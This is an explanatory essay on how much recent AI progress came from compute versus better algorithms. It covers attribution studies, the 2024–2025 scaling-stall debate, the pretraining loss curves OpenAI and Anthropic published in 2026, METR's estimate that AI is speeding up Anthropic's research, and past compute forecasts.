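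They also divided the fall in perplexity between compute and better methods using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose more compute alone would lower perplexity from 100 to 40, better methods alone would lower it to 70, and both together would lower it to 30. Compute contributes 60 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, for an average of 50. Methods contribute 30 or 10, for an average of 20. Compute's share is then 50 of the 70 points, or 71%.

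On this measure, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the gains to compute, which includes both larger models and extra data, and 5–40% to algorithms. The table shows three of their comparisons. An RNN, or recurrent network, is the simpler forerunner of the LSTM.

| Models compared | Larger models | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
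| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Algorithms contributed a smaller share of the progress in later years, probably because spending on compute grew faster and not because research slowed. For image recognition, the split was more even. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu that attributed 25–70% of the gains to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to more data.

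The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Newer models also tended to use more compute, so the two causes are hard to separate with any formula. Ho and colleagues warned that some methods might help large models much more than small ones.

### Methods that help more at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes since the LSTM, including the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data, better division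 of text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, the total for small models was under 100-fold.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. A gap of this kind widens with scale. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.08) for an old method and C^(−0.10) for a new one, where C is compute, then the efficiency gain grows as

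C^(0.10 ÷ 0.08 − 1) = C^0.25

In this made-up case, every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the new method's advantage ten times larger. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. Following Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute between model size and data multiplies this by 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and Hoffmann's advice account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

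The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The team extrapolated the curves to roughly 100,000 times that much compute, so a small error in either slope would change the 352-fold figure a lot. The LSTMs may also have done worse than they could have, because few researchers have studied how best to scale them.

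The benefit of an improvement in training can depend on how much compute is used. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a method that enlarges a network during training. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer grew with compute, and a run with eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the trend matched the prediction. Switching to a better web text dataset, by contrast, gave the same proportional gain at every scale.

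### How this changes the split

If a method helps only at large scale, the gain requires both the method and the compute. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much of the progress required both. They estimate that all the improvements together might give only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The table starts with an LSTM trained at that scale and ends with a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

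| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, with the old methods | 1.3 million | 63% |
| Better methods, at the old scale | 20 | 14% |
| Extra benefit of the better methods at the new scale | 168 | 23% |

More compute alone would have produced 63% of the progress, and new methods alone would have produced about 14%. The remaining 23% required both, so compute's share is 63% if that portion is excluded and 86% if it is included.

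The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year. The model's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

This matters less over short periods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its methods from the year before would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company tested the new methods at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, it might find a 2.5-fold gain. Compute grows only a few-fold in a year, so the distortion should be smaller than in a comparison with LSTMs from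 a decade earlier.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better training data explains most of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms. An older model may do better than a newer one on obscure forum posts and internet spam, but nobody tests for that. Newer models are trained on text that is closer to what people want from them. The essay notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from AI laboratories.

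The spending shows that developers value good data, but it doesn't measure how much compute good data saves. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web collections differed in efficiency by less than a factor of three, while the new collection introduced with the comparison was reportedly ten times as efficient. A tenfold gain is large for one change but much smaller than the total gain since 2012, which is in the thousands. Better data could still be the main source of recent gains, because the transformer and Hoffmann's correction were one-time improvements.

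### "The Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument that compute matters most in the long run. Sutton argues from the history of AI that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first but then held the programs back, and that simpler methods able to use more computation overtook them.

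Sutton's first example is chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed features.

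Algorithms still matter in Sutton's lesson, which is to choose general methods, above all search and learning, that keep improving as compute grows. The transformer fits this description well if its advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. AlexNet also fits it, although its designers built in one piece of human knowledge, that an edge looks the same anywhere in a picture.

Sutton's examples are all successes chosen in hindsight, and they don't measure how much of the progress came from compute. He also attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation, but since 2018 faster chips have accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The rest came mainly from buying more chips and running them for longer, which can stop when the money runs out.

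### Small models that beat larger ones

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the belief that bigger models are always better. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and more and more large models scored below the best small one. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), an earlier essay, presents much of the same evidence.

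Hooker attributes some of the progress to better data, training on instructions and human preferences, and techniques such as retrieving documents or reasoning step by step, which add little or no training compute. She also argues that deep networks learn inefficiently. Common patterns are easy to learn, so a larger model uses most of its extra capacity for rare ones. The next big gain in efficiency will probably need a different architecture.

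However, parameter count is a poor measure of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters but used only about 5 times as much compute. This is still a large gain in efficiency for models released less than a year apart.

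BLOOM is a weaker example. Its developers trained it on about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter, which is a tenth of the ratio Hoffmann's team later recommended. *Scaling AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that BLOOM was not among the best models of its time because a smaller model can do better if it is trained for longer.

Small models can also depend on large ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives two reasons why leading models have shrunk. Developers train them on more tokens than is compute-optimal under the scaling laws, so they are cheaper to run, and they use distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large "teacher" and 10²³ to train a small "student", the student accounts for only about 1% of the total. The teacher's compute is easier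 to justify if it is used to train many students, but the teacher still has to be trained first. Hooker also lists distillation among the causes of progress.

The examples show that newer methods get more from the same compute. Evidence that extra compute has stopped helping would be a large model that does no better than a small one trained with the same methods and data. Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outscored the 8-billion one, which suggests that extra compute still helps. Hooker expects models to keep growing in the short term but doubts that growth will remain the best way to improve them. Sutton could accept a new architecture as the next big advance if it used computation well.

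### Do better algorithms need large experiments?

If researchers need a lot of compute to discover better methods, then algorithmic progress is also partly due to compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. Kaplan's advice on model size is a clear example. It was based on small models, and Hoffmann's team corrected it using hundreds of training runs, some of them much larger.

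Some of the most valuable ideas took little computing power to test. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, trained its largest model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. Large experiments seem to matter more for choosing and tuning methods than for inventing them, though no study has measured how much algorithmic progress depends on research compute.

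### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, measured efficiency with a scale that combines many benchmarks. Its estimates are higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score. It looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware, leaving an efficiency gain of about 3× a year.

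*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gives a far higher figure. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with less training compute than any before them, and estimates that the compute needed fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The estimate includes gains from distillation, better data and training after pretraining. It also measures how quickly developers can catch up with an existing result, which is usually easier than achieving it first.

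The table combines these rates with training compute growth of 5× a year, the current estimate for frontier language models. Compute's share of the progress is log 5 ÷ (log 5 + log of the efficiency growth).

| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency growth per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 61% |
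| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× | 59% |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60× | 28% |

Three of the rates are close together, but they do not confirm one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) questions a similar agreement among Ho's figure, the figure in *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ho's figure concerns training, while the one in *The Price of Progress* concerns use, where distillation can lower the cost without making the training of the largest models more efficient.

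The evidence suggests that compute accounted for more than half of the progress in language-model pretraining from 2012 to 2023, and for a larger share if we include the methods that need it. In image recognition, compute and algorithms contributed about equally. For more recent models, the same calculation puts compute's share at 59% using the falling cost of running open models and 28% using MIRI's estimate. Reinforcement learning makes the recent split even harder to estimate, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

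## Did scaling stall in 2024 and 2025?

In late 2024, news reports said that larger language models were no longer improving as much as their developers had hoped. OpenAI's figures later showed that its models had become only slightly better at predicting text between early 2023 and late 2025. But scores on useful tasks began rising faster in late 2024, because developers found that extra compute improved models more when used for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning than for pretraining. In 2026, pretraining also began to improve quickly again.

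### The reports of late 2024

On 9 November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees doubted that it was reliably better at tasks such as programming. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations. It also reported that Anthropic had delayed its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, whose improvement seemed too small to justify its size and cost.

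Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters in the same month that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a December talk, he attributed this to the supply of text, which could not keep up with growing computing power because there is only one internet. His view carried weight because he had been one of the first researchers to bet on scale. The idea soon reached policy research, where Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws assumed progress would come from ever larger pretraining, just as that approach "may be hitting a wall".

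The evidence for a stall was thin, because the reports relied mostly on unnamed employees and no company published a loss or a test score for its disappointing model. It was also misleading to compare Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while Orion took only about ten times as much as GPT-4. Scaling laws also predict that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so a model could follow them exactly and still disappoint people who expected another jump like GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that there was no wall.

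### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API less than five months later.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and did better on many tasks, including coding and search. It very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until then, every GPT model had used more than its predecessor, and each new whole-number version had used roughly 100 times as much as the last.

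Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI got more for its money from post-training, the work that follows pretraining and now consists largely of reinforcement learning. Developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pretraining adds $400 million, while tripling post-training adds $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

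The new methods also let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In the example, the developer would then spend $22 million instead of $202 million. The tenfold figure is rough because Epoch AI had little data and the saving depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked enough suitable training problems, as well as the time and compute for the necessary experiments. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023.

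A shortage of chips may also have mattered. When GPT-4.5 came out, Altman said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs and needed more before it could offer the model to ordinary subscribers. After GPT-5 launched, he told reporters that the company had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them.

OpenAI probably had enough chips for one more large training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A run as expensive as Grok 4's, at $490 million, would have taken about 5% of the 2025 total. Serving the resulting model to hundreds of millions of people would have been harder, because a larger model needs more compute for every token. But OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one, so Epoch AI is unsure how much the cost of inference affected the decision. The chip shortage explains GPT-4.5's slow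 release better than it explains GPT-5's smaller training run.

### How reasoning models used the compute

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it produces 21 times as many tokens as a model that gives a 500-token answer directly.

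OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, while o1 solved 74% on the first attempt. The score rose to 83% when o1 tried each problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer.

OpenAI trained o3, the next model in the series, with about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. Their 90% ranges do not overlap, so the difference is probably real.

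Tests of o3 also showed that extra computation during inference alone can improve a model's results. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation gave an early version of the model a set of visual puzzles. It solved 76% when it made six attempts at each puzzle and 88% when it made 1,024, which took 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had included public practice puzzles from the same collection in o3's training, which may have raised both scores, but the 12-point gain came entirely from the extra computation during inference.

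Compute for reasoning could grow so quickly because it started from a low level. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the compute for pretraining, it would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Each further increase after that would add a lot to the total cost. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that this pace could not last much more than a year, and that the compute for OpenAI's final training runs would start growing again.

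### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models (the models as they are after pretraining). These figures bear directly on the reports of 2024. OpenAI measured all the models on the same test data, which came from its own code and was not in the training data. The table gives some of the losses. Two of the later ones come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. The perplexities are calculated from the losses.

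| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that, except in GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3.

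Cotra and Denain (2026) measured the change for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted one straight line to the models released up to February 2026 and another to those released later. The loss fell by 0.022 a year in the first period and by 0.156 a year in the second, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken nearly seven years. The estimated speedup depends on how one fits the lines, and METR later gave a range of four to ten times.

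The losses also allow a rough test of whether GPT-4.5 disappointed. OpenAI has since reached 0.732 on the same data, so at least 0.178 of GPT-4's loss was avoidable. In the corrected version of Hoffmann's scaling law, ten times the compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss, or 0.06 here. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by only 0.034, even though OpenAI also had two years to improve its methods. This gap fits the reports that Orion fell short of expectations, but it may not be meaningful, because the law was fitted to general text rather than code and the compute figures are estimates.

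Pachocki links the models' losses to their abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

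Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss by itself caused the breakthroughs, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki also says that loss has limits as a measure, since step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without changing its loss. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this data, and that as models approach it, smaller reductions should correspond to larger gains in ability.

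OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research. It reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

### Can the loss curve be trusted?

One reason for doubt is that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the losses for the change. If a passage takes 100 tokens at an average loss of 0.90 per token, the total loss is 90. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 95 tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has a loss of 90 ÷ 95, or about 0.95 per token.

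An error of this kind would make the models from GPT-4o onwards look worse than they were and understate the progress made in 2024. It could not cause the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies report the loss per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. This affects the exact value of each loss more than the comparison between models, because every model is tested on the same text and an unusually difficult passage raises all their losses. A bigger concern is that the text is all code from one company. OpenAI calls the loss on code a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Similarly, a later model trained on more code of the right kind could do better on this test without being much better in general.

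The Oxford researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Developers can change the loss without changing the finished product much, for example by adjusting how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining. If OpenAI changed its training method in early 2026, that could have caused part of the sudden fall.

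Results from two other companies make a pure artefact less likely. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's losses, measured on different data, also began to fall faster in 2026. They fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250). An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, a rate of 0.043 a year since April.

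Anthropic's pace thus roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose about sevenfold. Even the doubling may be a little too high, because the earlier models are dated by their release and the last one has no release date yet. METR sees the same difference and attributes part of it to OpenAI's unusually flat curve before 2026. Pretraining very probably sped up, but OpenAI's figures alone would exaggerate how much.

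### Jared Kaplan's reply

Anthropic released its models' losses on 4 December 2026 in answer to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing common limits on AI development partly on loss, as Pachocki had proposed.

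Most importantly for this question, the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports. Each company used its own test data, so the losses of Claude models cannot be compared with those of GPT models.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
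| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss stayed almost the same. The three Claude Sonnet models also improved with little change in loss, but by a smaller amount. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was much more capable.

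The scores also explain much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model, so better pretraining still made models more capable. But OpenAI had released the full version of o1 two months earlier, and that reasoning model, improved by a cheaper method than further pretraining, already scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-4.5.

Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with the publicly available ones, which favours Claude in comparisons between the companies. The AECI also draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its values do not exactly match Epoch AI's. Neither problem much affects comparisons among OpenAI's models.

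The loss and the scores also followed different trends in 2026. OpenAI's loss started to fall steeply early in the year, but neither the ECI nor METR's index began to rise faster at that point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an explanation that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed on 5 December. They think a model's score depends on both its base model and how well it uses additional output tokens, and that the balance between the two has changed over time at OpenAI.

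In an unfinished research note, METR hypothesizes that better use of tokens raised the scores in 2024 and 2025 while the base models barely improved. According to this hypothesis, much of the gain in 2026 came from better base models instead, so the scores could keep rising at about the same rate. This fits the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but testing it would require knowing how each model's scores change with the number of tokens it may use.

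### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish credits algorithms for many of the recent gains. Kaplan thinks that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for any single model.

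This seems inconsistent with training compute growing 5× a year. GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 5× a year, a model released in November 2026 would take almost 400 times as much. A Claude model below Anthropic's figure took at most about five times as much as GPT-4, which is growth of at most about 1.5× a year. It also took less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, released in 2025.

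The figures conflict mostly because they describe different models. Epoch AI's 5× figure covers the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most of the leading models since GPT-4, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had used more without clearly outperforming them. The most capable models were no longer those trained with the most compute, even before Anthropic said anything about its own models.

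Outside estimates may also be too high. McCandlish thinks that people generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need. If Epoch AI had made the same mistake with every large recent model, its trend would be too steep. For example, if its estimates for 2026 were five times too high and those for 2020 were correct, training compute would have grown by 3.8× a year since 2020 instead of 5×, which is noticeably slower but still fast.

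Anthropic's figure also covers only the training run that produces each model. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total may leave out most of the computation used to create it. Final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so a company can use far more compute while its released models hardly grow.

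The disclosure therefore barely changes estimates of how fast the largest training runs have grown. But it does make a model's own training compute a less reliable guide to its ability, at least when comparing models from different developers. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using good methods in 2026 can be far more capable than one trained with several times as much compute in 2025.

### Signs of faster progress since 2024

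Test scores did not stall in 2024 and 2025. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these caused it, because developers also had better data and newer chips. But o1 and o3 scored many points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss, which is much more direct evidence that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised scores.

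Progress at Anthropic shows signs of speeding up further. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied the company's benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period includes most of the first year of reasoning models, so the doubling is on top of the gains they brought.

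METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its best-known figure, 1.9, comes from Anthropic's scores on the AECI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. So the speed-up is probably larger at Anthropic than in the industry as a whole.

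This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, progress in the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the usual pace before and after it. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer internal models, whose AECI scores kept rising quickly, from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November.

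METR gives some reasons its estimate might be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI doing research?

METR attributes most of the speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research rather than to faster growth in training compute, and tentatively puts AI's share at about 80%. If Anthropic now makes twice as much progress per year as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, then without AI's help the company would still progress 1.2 times as fast as before.

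The share applies to October 2026, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Claude Mythos Preview is a clear example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic did not publish the details of the advance, so outsiders cannot judge how important it was.

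Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR sees signs that AI working on its own will soon contribute more. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, that was twice what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly and one person's speed can differ from the company's. For example, suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work, while the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half, so the company would move only twice as fast, even if every answer in the poll were correct.

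The 80% figure is hard for anyone else to check. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

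ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended the cuts as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers a guide to moving faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but wrote that it was hard to say by exactly how much. OpenAI attributes less of its own recent gains to automation. But it was describing pretraining losses, while METR was describing overall test scores at another company, so both accounts can be right.

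## What did forecasters expect, and were they right?

Forecasters who extended OpenAI's 2018 growth rate expected far more training compute than anyone has used, while those who started from costs at the time expected too little spending. Most forecasts of capability made before 2024 were too low, including some by people who were paid for accuracy. Sceptics were right that larger pretraining runs would not be enough, but mostly wrong about how soon progress would slow.

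### How long could the 2018 trend last?

After finding that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". The largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies used most of their chips for inference and could move some to training. Cost and physics would eventually set limits, but OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, was more definite when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years."

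Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford it:

years left = T × log₁₀(largest budget ÷ current cost)

T is the time it takes for the cost of the largest experiment to rise tenfold. Compute grew tenfold in about a year, but chips also became cheaper, so Carey put T at 1.1–1.4 years. The starting cost was $10 million, a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero including trial runs.

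| Who pays | Largest budget for one experiment | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| A technology company | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 |

The company's budget was about what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The government's budget was 1% of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's peak share. Carey allowed up to ten years in case new hardware made computing 1,000 times cheaper. The formula for T contains a small error, but correcting it shortens the limits in the table by only three to six months.

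The trend ended long before money ran out. Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) dates its end to about when OpenAI published its post. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 500,000-fold from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-4 in March 2023. It actually grew about 125-fold, so Brockman's forecast was too high by a factor of several thousand.

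Carey's limit was meant only as an upper bound, and it held. Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, a fortieth of the company budget in the table. But Alphabet expected capital spending of $195–205 billion in 2026, about as much as Carey thought only a government could afford. That money pays for many things besides training, but it shows how quickly a company's spending limit can rise when the company expects AI to earn money.

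In *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, Lohn and Musser (2022), of the research centre CSET, extended the 2018 rate, a doubling every 3.4 months, to show that it could not last. By June 2026, a single model would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. Halving the price of computing would delay this by only 3.4 months. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

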